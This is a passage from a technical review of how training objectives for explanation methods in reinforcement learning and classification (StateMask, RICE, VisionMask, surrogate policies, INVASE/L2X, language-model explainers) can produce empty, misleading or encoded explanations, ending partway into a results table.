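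Because a game can be lost only once, the losses from randomising separate steps also don't add up. Suppose an agent has to keep its balance for 150 steps and gets 1 point if it never falls, but a single random action at any step makes it fall. Randomising one step loses 1 point, and so does randomising all 150. With a bonus of 0.01 for each randomised step, randomising just one isn't worthwhile, but randomising all of them earns 1.5 points in bonuses if we ignore discounting. The best mask therefore randomises every step, and its reader would wrongly conclude that no step mattered.

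In general, blinding the agent at every step scores higher than never blinding it if α times the number of steps exceeds the return the agent would lose by always acting at random. A bonus that is safe in short episodes can therefore empty the explanation in long ones.

### Games where the weight was zero

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues tried five values of w: 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. They chose 0.001 for Connect 4, Breakthrough and DouDizhu, 0.0001 for Pong, and 0.00001 for Tic-Tac-Toe. For the other five games (CartPole, Pendulum, StarCraft II and the two contests between simulated robots), they chose 0.

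With w at 0, the objective no longer rewards blinding, and the trivial mask is optimal again. The mask net may still not learn it because of where training starts. A new network with two outputs usually gives them roughly equal probabilities. Training then makes blinding less likely where a random action does harm, but where it does none, the objective favours neither output. Those steps would keep an importance of about 0.5, while the importance of critical steps would rise towards 1. The ranking would be right, but the scores would depend on the network's starting point and on when training stopped.

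The margin δ in StateMask's ceiling on the return may also move the mask net away from the trivial mask, which never blinds the agent. Under that mask, the return equals the target agent's, which exceeds the ceiling by δ, so λ grows slowly. Once λ passes 1, the mask net learns to lower the return, and this incentive disappears only when the masked return is about δ/2 below the target agent's. The mask net lowers the return by blinding the agent at steps where random actions do damage.

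The masks from these five games do contain information. In CartPole, where the maximum reward is 500, Cheng and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. This lowered the reward by an average of 128 for StateMask and 79 for the next best method. But a mask can rank steps usefully without blinding the agent at many of them. Blinding probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 rank two steps, even though the mask almost never blinds the agent at either.

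### What narrow sweeps can show

Cheng and colleagues describe StateMask as insensitive to w because its fidelity scores in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass changed little across the five values. They add that the sparsity term can increase the share of steps that the mask blinds. Both can be true because the fidelity score depends on which steps rank highest, not on how many the mask blinds. But for a reader who wants to know which steps are critical, the number of marked steps is part of the explanation.

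For RICE, Cheng and colleagues tried α at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and again found that fidelity scores changed little. Their text gives 0.01 for every task, but their table of settings gives 0.0001, so it is unclear which value they used for their main results.

All three values are small compared with the returns at stake. The table shows the largest total bonus, without discounting, that a mask could receive by blinding every step.

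| Task | Steps | Reward at stake | Largest total bonus at α = 0.0001 | Largest total bonus at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 1,000 | return of 2,024 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cage Challenge 2 (network defence) | 180, over three episodes | return of −23.64 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 50 | return of −5.79 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Malware mutation | at most 10 | 10 for evading the detector | 0.001 | 0.1 |

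In HalfCheetah, even at the largest α, blinding everything would be worthwhile only if an agent that acted at random throughout kept more than 99.5% of the trained agent's return. The trained agent earns about 2 points per step, and α = 0.0001 rewards blinding only where a random action reduces the return by less than 0.0001 points. Random forces on the joints of a running robot presumably reduce it by more than that at almost every step. A fully trained mask would then be close to the trivial one, and the fidelity scores would depend on small differences between probabilities near zero.

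A sweep over these values can show that the fidelity score doesn't depend on the exact choice of a small α, but not at which α the explanation becomes empty. For the ten-step agent, all three values blind the same four steps, so the sweep would show no sensitivity, even though an α of 0.05 blinds nine steps and an α of 1 blinds all ten. A more informative test would raise α until the mask blinds every step and report the share of blinded steps at each value.

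### Testing the unmarked steps as well

StateMask and RICE check whether the agent can do without the unmarked steps but not whether it needs the marked ones, so the trivial mask passes. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) adds a check of the second kind.

The method uses videos of episodes and their returns, and does not need the agent's actions. One network, the return predictor, learns to estimate the return from the video frames. Another, the detector, gives each frame a number m between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the frame by m before passing it to the predictor, so m = 0 blanks the frame and m = 1 leaves it unchanged.

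The detector minimises the sum of three losses, each with its own fixed weight:

λₛ × error(frames × m) + λᵣ × (sum of m) − λᵥ × error(frames × (1 − m)).

The importance-preservation loss is the predictor's error when it sees the marked frames. Marking every frame makes this loss small, so Liu and colleagues add a compactness loss that grows with the amount marked. They found the two losses hard to balance, because the detector may drop critical frames to keep the mask compact. The reverse loss is the negative of the predictor's error when it sees the unmarked frames. If the detector misses an important frame, the predictor can use that frame to predict the return accurately, which raises the reverse loss.

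Liu and colleagues tested the losses in a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the states they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picks up the key. The F1 score combines the share of the detector's marked states that are correct with the share of labelled states that it finds.

| Losses used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Importance preservation only | 68.98% |
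| Importance preservation and compactness | unstable |
| Compactness and reverse | 74.42% |
| Importance preservation and reverse | 76.09% |
| All three | 80.28% |

With importance preservation alone, the detector marked every state as critical. Adding compactness led it to mark none. Replacing compactness with the reverse loss led it to mark most states, including many non-critical ones.

The F1 scores understate these failures. Marking every state as critical gives the reader no information, yet it scores 69%, only 11 points below the full method. If Liu and colleagues calculated F1 in the usual way, about 53% of the states must have carried the label "critical" to produce that score.

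A reverse term could also help with steps that can replace each other. In the earlier example, an agent passes two keys but needs only one, so the best mask without this term marks only one as critical. Suppose the objective subtracts w for each marked step, plus v times the return the agent still gets when it acts at random at the marked steps. Marking one key scores 1 − w − v, because the agent can still open the door with the other key. Marking both scores 1 − 2w, because the agent gets nothing without either key. The best mask therefore marks both keys if v is larger than w.

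The reverse loss has its own weakness, because it rewards the detector for misleading the predictor as well as for withholding information from it. Suppose the agent won. If the unmarked frames contain no information and the predictor gives a 50% probability of a win, its cross-entropy error is 0.69. If those frames look like a defeat and it gives a 1% probability, the error is 4.61. The detector can therefore increase its reward by leaving misleading frames unmarked, whether or not the frames it marks are important.

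The detector also only partly masks ordinary states. Its average confidence was 88% for states just before or after the agent opened the locked door and 54% for ordinary states. The predictor therefore receives ordinary frames at about half strength, so the mask isn't evidence that the predictor could make its predictions without them.

The method also differs from StateMask, which changes the agent's actions and lets the game continue, in that Liu and colleagues change only the predictor's input. A frame where the agent stands beside the ball is good evidence of success, even if the agent has no difficult choice left to make. They also tested the marks on actions, and found that disturbing a Pong agent's actions at the 30 highest-ranked states lowered its win rate by 78 percentage points, against 65 for the best earlier method. They then trained the detector on videos of a single agent and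 attacked an agent trained from a different random seed. The drop was only 31 points, compared with 63 for 30 randomly chosen states. Training the detector on several agents' videos raised its drop to 85 points.

### A classifier whose masks became zero

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mask that emptied completely. The system, XSEC, classifies files, websites and network traffic, for example as malicious or harmless, and explains its own decisions. It does not explain a reinforcement-learning agent, but its objective raises the same problem. Each of XSEC's masks selects some features of the input, and the classifier compares the selected features with patterns it has learned for each class.

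Besides classification error, the training loss includes a sparsity term that penalises large masks and a term that penalises masks for being similar to one another. A binary term penalises m × (1 − m) for every mask entry m, which pushes entries towards 0 or 1. Shreekumar and colleagues explain that an entry of 0.5 would halve the number of links in a PDF without indicating whether that number is relevant. The same objection applies to the half-strength frames in the video detector.

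An all-zero mask minimises both the sparsity loss and the binary loss. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed the similarity term, training on the phishing dataset produced only all-zero masks, which gave every feature of every website an importance of zero. They attribute this to the sparsity and binary terms, which favour zeros when no term discourages identical masks.

The classification term should have resisted the collapse, because a classifier that receives only zeros has to give every website the same label. On this dataset, that means 50% accuracy, compared with 94% for the full system. Either the other terms outweighed this loss of accuracy, or training reached the empty masks and got stuck there. The stability score did not reveal the failure because it measures whether repeated runs of the explanation procedure give the same result. It was a perfect 1.0 for every version of XSEC,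 including this one.

Restoring the similarity term prevents the collapse on this dataset, but the term does not directly rule out empty masks. It measures the angle between masks, which stays the same when they shrink. Masks that select different features could approach zero together without the term penalizing them, so the protection may depend on the weights and the data.

### Fixed weights, constraints and learned multipliers

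A fixed weight limits the return lost at each blinded step. A constraint can instead set how many steps the mask must blind, as in the derivation of StateMask, or limit the total return lost. The table applies each rule to the earlier ten-step agent and to another agent whose return falls by 0.10 for each of its ten steps that is blinded. For both agents, losses add up across steps, and the mask may blind each step with any probability.

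| Rule | Ten-step agent from before | Agent with ten equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.05 per blinded step | blinds 9, loses 0.10 | blinds 0, loses 0 |
| Blind at least 60% of steps, at the lowest cost | blinds 6, loses 0.04 | blinds 6, loses 0.60 |
| Blind as many steps as possible, but lose at most 0.05 | blinds 6.5 on average, loses 0.05 | blinds 0.5 on average, loses 0.05 |

Requiring the mask to blind a set share of steps works badly for the agent whose steps all matter equally. The mask has to treat six steps as unimportant, although each matters as much as the four it keeps. StateMask's constraint is an average over all states, so a mask could partly avoid this by blinding more steps in episodes where the agent's actions matter little. But choosing c would still mean guessing in advance how much of the agent's behaviour is unimportant.

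A limit on the lost return fits the purpose of a time-step mask better. It can always be met, because a mask that never blinds the agent loses no return. It also rules out the mask that blinds all 150 balancing steps, because that mask loses the full point of return. A similar constraint on XSEC, such as a minimum accuracy of 90%, would exclude its all-zero masks.

For the ten-step agent, the limit gives a result that no fixed α selects. Ramirez and colleagues claim this advantage for constraints in general. A learned multiplier can look for this result by adjusting α during training until the loss meets the limit. Here α would settle around 0.02. As α rises past that value, the best mask changes from one that blinds four steps and loses nothing to one that blinds nine and loses 0.10, twice the limit. Training could therefore keep switching between the two masks.

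Even if training does settle, the limit does not fully determine the explanation. Blinding any one of the five equally important steps loses 0.02. One mask could blind each of them half of the time. Another could always blind two, blind a third half of the time, and never blind the other two. Both masks lose exactly 0.05, but the second gives the five steps importance scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.

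Limiting the lost return also requires estimating it accurately. If an agent gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and wins 95% of its games, its average return over 500 games has a standard error of about 0.02, which is large compared with a limit of 0.05.

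## Action agreement: input masks and surrogate policies

A time-step mask shows when the agent's choices affect the return, but not what in the image made it choose a particular action. Methods that try to explain this choice usually reward an explanation for reproducing the agent's action. They can train on recorded observations, because scoring an explanation requires only the agent's immediate response, not the rest of the game. Reproducing a bad move earns the same reward as reproducing a good one, so these objectives don't inherently favor explanations that hide the agent's mistakes.

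### One mask for every action

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents VisionMask, an explainer that produces input masks for agents that play from images. The mask network's only input is the image given to the target agent. It outputs one mask for each action, seven in Super Mario Bros and nine in the racing game Enduro. Each mask gives every pixel a value m between 0 and 1, and the reader looks at the mask for the action that the agent chose.

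To score a mask, VisionMask builds two images from it:

kept image = m × pixel + (1 − m) × fill

removed image = (1 − m) × pixel + m × fill.

The fill is normally the game's background, such as empty sky. The target agent then responds to both images, and its responses determine the loss.

VisionMask keeps the agent's network fixed but passes gradients back through it to train the mask network. This works because the mask values are continuous and the agent responds in a single step, so VisionMask doesn't need policy gradients. Unlike StateMask, it needs access to the agent's internals during training. Zuo and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because, once trained, it needs only the agent's observation and action.

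### The three terms of the loss

The loss adds an action term, an entropy term and an area term, the last two with fixed weights.

For the action term, let z(i, j) be the agent's score for action j when it sees the image kept by the mask for action i. These scores are logits, the numbers that the agent's network converts into probabilities. If the agent chose action a in the original image, the term is, up to a constant factor,

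− log [ exp z(a,a) / Σⱼ exp z(a,j) ] − log [ exp z(a,a) / Σᵢ exp z(i,a) ].

The first part is small if the agent still chooses action *a* when it receives only the input that *a*'s mask keeps. The second part is small if *a* scores higher under its own mask than under the masks for the alternative actions.

Suppose the agent chose left over right. Under the mask for left, left scores 2 and right scores 0, so the first part is 0.13. If left scores 1 under the mask for right, the second part is 0.31. Lowering that score to −1 reduces the second part to 0.05.

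In this state, training therefore rewards the mask for right only for lowering the agent's score for left. It doesn't require the agent to go right when it sees the image through that mask. Zuo and colleagues left out this requirement because they gave priority to the chosen action. The mask for right could even blank the whole image, if that lowers the score for left. Anything the mask shows about why the agent would go right has to come from training on other states, in which the agent did go right. Comparing the two masks therefore answers "why left and not right?" less well than it appears to.

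The entropy term is the average of p × log p over the agent's action probabilities for the removed image. It is lowest when all actions are equally likely, so the unmarked pixels should not lead the agent to prefer any action. This avoids a weakness of the video detector's reverse loss, which rewarded unmarked pixels that misled the agent. With two actions, probabilities of 50% and 50% give −0.35, while 1% and 99% give −0.03, a worse score regardless of which action is more likely.

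But an agent can still strongly prefer one action when it sees nothing useful. A Mario agent that has run right through almost every level may still run right when it sees only sky. The entropy term would then reward the mask network for leaving in pixels that make the agent less certain of its action, even if those pixels matter.

The area term is the distance between a mask's average value and a chosen number, a_max:

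| average m − a_max |.

The area penalty is there because a mask that keeps every pixel would otherwise be ideal. Zuo and colleagues describe a_max as a ceiling and want to allow empty masks for actions that the agent did not choose, but the formula makes a_max a target. With a_max at 0.1, an empty mask receives the same penalty as one that covers 20% of the image. This discourages the collapse to empty masks seen with some sparsity terms, but it also encourages the explainer to mark a tenth of the screen when the agent reacted to one small object.

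In Super Mario Bros, Zuo and colleagues tried a_max at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The agent's action stayed the same in 94.5% to 95.9% of states, with no trend, while a measure of mask concentration fell from 79.0% to 48.1%. Action agreement gives hardly any reason to prefer one of these settings, so the size of the marked area mostly reflects the designer's choice.

### Results in six games

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on states it had not seen in training. They used three measures of faithfulness, which this report calls fidelity scores. Accuracy is the share of states in which the agent chooses the same action for the kept image as for the original. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those marked most important, and averages the probability of the chosen action along the way. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better.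 They measured complexity by sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the importance.

Each cell gives VisionMask's score first and then the best score of any other method, in percent.

| Game | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 / 92.2 | 67.6 / 49.0 | 20.4 / 18.9 | 82.3 / 98.3 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 33.3 | 80.0 / 90.2 |
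| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 34.3 / 30.0 | 6.4 / 7.6 | 97.6 / 97.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 62.8 / 59.2 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 89.5 / 96.6 |
| VizDoom (3D shooter) | 87.8 / 84.2 | 18.1 / 17.6 | 14.2 / 14.4 | 47.8 / 96.4 |
| Highway (driving) | 98.1 / 97.6 | 25.8 / 25.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 | 84.8 / 83.9 |

VisionMask leads on all three fidelity scores except deletion in Super Mario Bros. Its lead in accuracy is unsurprising because the first part of its action term rewards nearly the same thing. Its insertion score in Super Mario Bros is more impressive, but its leads in VizDoom and Highway are half a point or less.

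The robustness test measured how much a mask can change when the image changes slightly. RISE, which tries out random masks, was the most robust method in every game, scoring 0.01% in Enduro against 0.5% for VisionMask (lower is better). But RISE's sparseness in Enduro was only 0.5%. Its maps mark almost every pixel as about equally important, so they have little room to change.

With only the action term in its loss, VisionMask scored 96.7% on accuracy, 56.7% on insertion and 24.0% on sparseness in Super Mario Bros. Adding the entropy term changed each score by at most 0.2 points. Adding the area term as well raised insertion to 67.6% and sparseness to 62.3%, and lowered accuracy to 95.9%. The main results list the same accuracy, insertion and deletion scores but a sparseness of 82.3%. Zuo and colleagues credit the contrast between actions for VisionMask's lead over an earlier mask network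 built for image classifiers. However, none of their comparisons removes only that contrast, and the two methods also differ in how they limit mask size.

### Where a simple surrogate should agree

A surrogate policy is also trained to copy the agent's actions, but it has to be simple enough to read, so it usually cannot match the agent in every state. Where it fails to match depends on the training objective.

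Suppose an agent goes left in a common situation, which makes up 90% of its decisions, and right in a rare one. The wrong action loses 0.01 in reward in the common situation and 1 in the rare one. A surrogate limited to one action would match 90% of the agent's actions by always going left, but lose an average of 0.1 per decision. If it always went right, it would match only 10% of the agent's actions but lose an average of 0.009.

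Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed a method for such cases. They have share trading in mind, where most decisions hardly affect the profit and a few determine most of it. Their surrogate is a linear model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and turns the sums into action probabilities. It learns by maximising

expected advantage − w × imitation loss.

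The expected advantage is the average of A(s,a), the target agent's advantage function, over states s that the agent visits and actions a that the surrogate would take there. The imitation loss is the sum over states and actions of

( π_surrogate(a|s) − π_target(a|s) )².

In the example, with states weighted by how often the agent visits them, a w of 0.01 would make the surrogate go right. This keeps the return high, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent goes right, although it goes left nine times in ten.

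Dispoto and colleagues derive the two terms from a lower bound on the surrogate's return:

η(surrogate) − η(target) ≥ expected advantage − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D²,

where D is the largest difference between the two policies. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier in front of D² is 495,000. Their experiments in control tasks use a w of 0.01 or 0.001. The bound therefore motivates the shape of the objective, but it gives no guarantee at these weights. It also limits only how much worse than the agent the surrogate can be, and a surrogate that does better satisfies it easily.

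### A surrogate that is better than its agent

The two terms conflict when the agent makes a mistake. The delivery robot from the earlier example always takes the busy corridor and arrives on time in 40% of runs, although the quiet corridor would get it there on time in 90%. The advantage of the busy corridor is 0, because that is what the robot does anyway, and the advantage of the quiet one is 0.5. If the surrogate takes the quiet corridor with probability q, its score for this choice is

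0.5q − 2wq²,

which is highest at q = 1/(8w), or at q = 1 if that value is above 1.

| w | Probability that the surrogate takes the quiet corridor | Surrogate's on-time rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 1.25% | 41% |

At w = 0.01, the surrogate never takes the same action as the robot. Someone who reads it as an explanation would think the robot avoids busy corridors and look elsewhere for the cause of the late deliveries. No finite w gives a perfect copy, because the squared loss has zero slope at q = 0 while the advantage term still rises. The right w also depends on the reward scale. If an on-time delivery earned 100 points instead of 1, w would need to be 100 times larger to give the same surrogate.

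Whether this happens depends on where the advantages come from. Dispoto and colleagues take them from the target agent's own value estimates, and the agents in their experiments always choose the action they estimate to be best. No alternative can then have a positive advantage, even if it is actually better. If the robot wrongly estimated that the busy corridor was faster, the surrogate would reproduce that error. The conflict would appear if someone measured the advantages by playing out both choices, or if the agent sometimes chose actions it estimated to be worse.

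Dispoto and colleagues found that the advantage term helped most when many actions had the same effect. They altered a pole-balancing task so that several of its 100 actions applied the same force. Adding the advantage term gave a higher average return than imitation alone, with less variation across six training runs. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, imitation alone was enough.

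Dispoto and colleagues also explained an agent that trades a financial instrument. The surrogate learned to buy when the volume of the best buying offers exceeds that of the best selling offers, and to sell when it doesn't. A standard importance measure for the agent's own model had rated most of its many input features as important. They take this as a sign that the surrogate reveals a pattern the importance measure did not detect. But the surrogate is linear, so it might instead have dropped whatever it could not represent. They compare the two policies' profits, which cannot settle this because different trades can earn similar profits. The share of decisions on which the policies agree would be better evidence.

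### How a mask can give away the action

VisionMask uses the target agent to score its masks. Some earlier methods instead train a second network, a predictor, to produce the answer from what the mask leaves visible. In *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), a selector network chooses which input features to show, a predictor guesses the label from them, and a baseline network reduces noise in the training signal. *INVASE* was designed for ordinary prediction tasks, but its selector learns by policy gradient, as StateMask's does. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) gives *INVASE*'s loss as the gap between predictions from all features and from the selected ones, plus a penalty λ for each feature shown.

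Training the selector and predictor together lets them develop a code in which the choice of inputs signals the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector called L2X to show a single pixel of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named the digit correctly in 96.0% of cases. One pixel is not enough to identify a digit, but the selector can recognise the digit first and then show a pixel in a different position for each one.

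Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal selector under this objective never shows more than one feature.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a test. An explanation encodes if

P(label | visible values, choice of what to show) ≠ P(label | visible values)

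for some explanations that actually occur. In their example, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither says anything about pneumonia, but anyone who knows the code can read off the diagnosis.

Encoding can be less blatant when some features determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors masks that omit these determining features. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Suppose an agent attends to the divers it can rescue when it has plenty of oxygen and to the surface when it doesn't. The explainer can use the oxygen gauge to choose which of the two to show, so it never needs to show the gauge itself. In three artificial datasets with such a determining feature, L2X and INVASE showed that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

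### Four pixels

In a hypothetical example, an agent sees four pixels, each bright or dark at random. It moves right if pixels 1 and 2 match and left if they differ, and it ignores pixels 3 and 4. The table shows how often three scorers would correctly predict the agent's action from each mask.

| What the mask shows | Pixels shown on average | Predictor trained with the explainer | Predictor trained on random masks | Target agent, with hidden pixels dark |
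|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel 3 for right, pixel 4 for left | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing for right, the bright one of pixels 1 and 2 for left | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Only the first mask accurately shows which pixels the agent uses. The second shows pixels that the agent ignores, but a predictor trained with the explainer learns to predict the action "right" when pixel 3 is visible. With any penalty on the number of visible pixels, the second mask scores better than the first.

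The target agent never learned this code, so it treats dark pixels in positions 1 and 2 as a match and always moves right. Scoring with the fixed target agent therefore reveals the flaw in the second mask.

The third mask exploits the agent's response to the fill. When the agent moved right, the mask hides everything, and the agent still moves right because it sees two dark pixels. When the agent moved left, one of the first two pixels was bright and the other dark, so the mask needs to show only the bright one. The agent's action never changes, and the mask shows a quarter as many pixels as the honest one. A reader would conclude that a single bright pixel makes the agent go left and that nothing in particular makes it go right.

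VisionMask uses the fixed target agent, so it avoids codes that a predictor has to learn but remains open to this kind. Its entropy term wouldn't help, because the agent moves right with certainty on every removed image, whether the mask is the honest one or the third. On a real screen, the mask network could also use thousands of partly faded pixels to draw patterns that push the agent towards an action. Zuo and colleagues tried a term that makes masks smoother, which should make such patterns harder to draw, and accuracy in Super Mario Bros fell only from 95.9% to 95.6%. This is weak evidence that VisionMask doesn't depend on fine patterns, but it doesn't show whether VisionMask depends on larger shapes.

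### Predictors trained on random masks

The other remedy is to train the predictor on masks that hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. The position of a visible pixel then carries no information during training, so the predictor must learn from the pixel values. Jethani and colleagues call this predictor EVAL-X when they use it to test explanations, and they also use such a predictor to train an explainer, REAL-X. EVAL-X clearly reveals the encoding on the handwritten digits.

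| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| *INVASE* | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. In every case of the three artificial datasets, REAL-X also selected the feature that decides which others matter, but it showed more irrelevant features than *INVASE*.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But this holds only if there is no limit on how much the explanation may show, and most useful explanations have to be short. They give an example with three random yes-or-no inputs. The third input determines which of the other two the label copies, and the label matches that input 90% of the time. If the explanation may show only one input, always showing the third gives an average log-probability of −0.69, the same as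 guessing, and always showing the first gives −0.61. Showing whichever input the label copies scores best, at −0.44, even though this explanation encodes, because it uses the third input to choose what to show and then hides it.

An explainer can also exploit associations the predictor has learned. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations for film-review predictions that encode the prediction by selecting words associated with it. None of these explanations, which ranged from 10 to 100 words, showed the drop in accuracy that would have flagged them as encoding. As they got longer, their accuracy under EVAL-X rose to 92.5%, the same as under the ordinary test.

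Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. It builds on a measure of how much the choice of which inputs to show reveals about the label beyond what the visible values reveal. This measure is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode.

A further drawback of using random-mask predictors to explain an agent is that they measure what the visible pixels reveal about the action, which can differ from what the agent uses. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle stays almost level with the ball. If an agent follows the paddle, a predictor that sees only the ball could still predict the agent's action, so a mask showing only the ball would get a high score. If the mask showed the ball in every state, it wouldn't even count as encoding. Running the fixed target agent on the masked input could reveal the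 problem, because the agent would have to act without seeing the paddle.

### Images the agent has never seen

The fixed agent's actions on masked inputs are also hard to interpret. Jethani and colleagues point out that masked inputs come from a different distribution than the model's training data, so nothing in its training determines how it should respond to them. If an agent changes its action when part of the screen is blanked out, the original action may have depended on the hidden content, or the blank patch itself may have caused the change.

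VisionMask's scores depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Zuo and colleagues trained it with several fills in Super Mario Bros. Filling with the background gave an insertion score of 67.5% and a sparseness of 62.3%, while black gave 51.7% and 28.5%. Black had the better (lower) deletion score, 16.8% against 20.4%. That could mean the masks trained with black ranked the pixels better, but it could instead mean that black patches disrupt the agent wherever they appear.

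Background fills look more familiar, but they can add information of their own. In Enduro, replacing a car with road shows the agent a clear road instead of hiding whether a car is there. In Seaquest, the fill combines empty sea with the background of the oxygen gauge, so an agent that sees it in place of the gauge may well respond as if it were out of oxygen. In one of Zuo and colleagues' own examples, an agent that was about to dive with a full tank stayed at the surface when they removed half of the oxygen bar. This is good evidence that the agent uses the gauge, but it shows the effect of low oxygen, not of a missing gauge.

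One could instead fill the hidden area with content that is plausible given the visible part, and average the agent's responses over several such fills. The images would then look normal, but the fill would restore the correlations that masking was supposed to break. If a mask showed only the ball in Pong, a plausible fill would put the opponent's paddle level with it, and an agent that follows the paddle would play as usual. Replacing the paddle with background would reveal that the mask omits what the agent uses, but the agent would then be responding to a kind of image it had never seen.

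## Text explanations rewarded for revealing the agent's action

A text can describe an agent's goals and reasons, but nobody can check those reasons directly. Some recent methods therefore reward a text if a reader can work out from it what the agent did. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model this way and hide the agent's action from it so that it cannot simply repeat the action, though it can still guess the action and state its guess.

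### How the reward works

Yang and colleagues' main test with a reinforcement-learning agent uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles between teams of units. They trained a policy for the allied units with a multi-agent version of PPO and recorded what it did. The explainer, an 8-billion-parameter language model, receives four consecutive steps from one unit's record, which include the position, health and weapon status of the visible units and all of the unit's actions except the last. It then writes a short analysis of the situation.

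Yang and colleagues use three language models as proxy readers. They give each model the record, the explanation and the words "Therefore, the missing action is", then calculate how likely each possible action is to come next. One of their examples has twelve possible actions: stopping, moving in one of four directions, attacking one of six enemies, and a placeholder for dead units.

These probabilities could serve as the reward directly. Yang and colleagues instead train another model, called a rectified flow, to produce similar probabilities, and they reward the explainer according to the flow model's average probability for the agent's true action. Each sentence earns the change that it brings about:

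reward for sentence k = p(true action | sentences 1 to k) − p(true action | sentences 1 to k − 1).

Suppose the true action has a probability of 0.15 before the explanation starts, and 0.20, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.90 after each of its four sentences. Each sentence's reward is the increase in that probability, so the rewards are 0.05, 0.15, 0.55 and 0. The last word receives an extra reward of 1 if the predicted action is correct. PPO trains the explainer to increase its reward, and training alternates between the flow model and the explainer for two rounds.

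The sentence rewards always add up to the final probability minus the initial one, which is 0.75 here. They make it easier to credit the sentence that helped, but they don't change which text gets the highest total reward.

### The flow model and its error bound

A rectified flow starts from random numbers, one for each possible action, and moves them gradually until they resemble a proxy reader's probabilities. A neural network v, which takes the record and the explanation into account, gives the direction of movement at each time t between 0 and 1. To train it, Yang and colleagues draw random numbers z₀, take a proxy reader's probabilities z₁, mix them into z = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀, and minimise the average of

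‖ (z₁ − z₀) − v(t, z) ‖².

The network thus learns to move in a straight line from the noise to the reader's answer. Starting from different noise gives different answers, and Yang and colleagues want this variation to reflect differences between human readers.

They also argue that the flow model corrects the errors of the proxy readers. Their theorem assumes that a proxy reader's scores equal the scores people would give plus Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and the same spread σᵣ for each of n actions. It then limits the distance between the flow model's scores and the human ones to

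ε + L × √n × |σ − σᵣ|.

Here ε is the flow model's error in matching the proxy readers, σ is the spread of its random starting numbers, and L, often close to 1, limits how much the flow can magnify differences. The distance measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Without a flow model, the limit is ε + √n × σᵣ. Choosing σ close to σᵣ would therefore remove nearly all of the noise.

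The proof has a gap. It adds three distances but sets one of them, between the proxy readers' scores and the human scores, to zero. The formula without a flow model puts that same distance at √n × σᵣ. With that term restored, the limit is no better than the one without a flow model unless the flow also matches the proxy readers more closely. Yang and colleagues' more general bound, for noise of any shape, includes the missing term.

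A simple case shows that the theorem fails as stated. Suppose there is one action, every person would score it 0, and the proxy readers' scores scatter around 0 with a spread of 1. A flow that starts from noise with a spread of 1 matches the proxy readers' scores without moving anything, so ε is 0 and the theorem implies a perfect match with the human scores. But the flow's scores still have a spread of 1 instead of all being 0.

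Even a correct theorem of this kind would add little, because training uses only the flow model's average score. Averaging enough raw proxy scores would also remove noise with a mean of zero. The harmful errors are those that all proxy readers share, and the assumption rules these out.

Language models and people can differ in this way. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked readers to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a social-media post, using hints written by language models. People were right 51.3% of the time, and a language model given the same task was right 76.4% of the time. Shu and colleagues then trained one explainer against a simulated reader fitted to the people's decisions and another against a simulated reader fitted to the language model's decisions. New human readers reached an estimated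 accuracy of 63.7% with hints from the first explainer and 55.1% with hints from the second.

### Results in StarCraft and on exam questions

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to multiple-choice questions, where the explainer sees the question and the reader has to infer the answer. The MMLU questions used here are exam questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology, and the MathQA questions are mathematical word problems. The table shows how often GPT-4o, which was not one of the proxy readers, inferred the right action or answer from an explanation.

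| Training of the explainer | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Full method without sentence rewards | 75.2% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Flow model without its attention layer | 66.2% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
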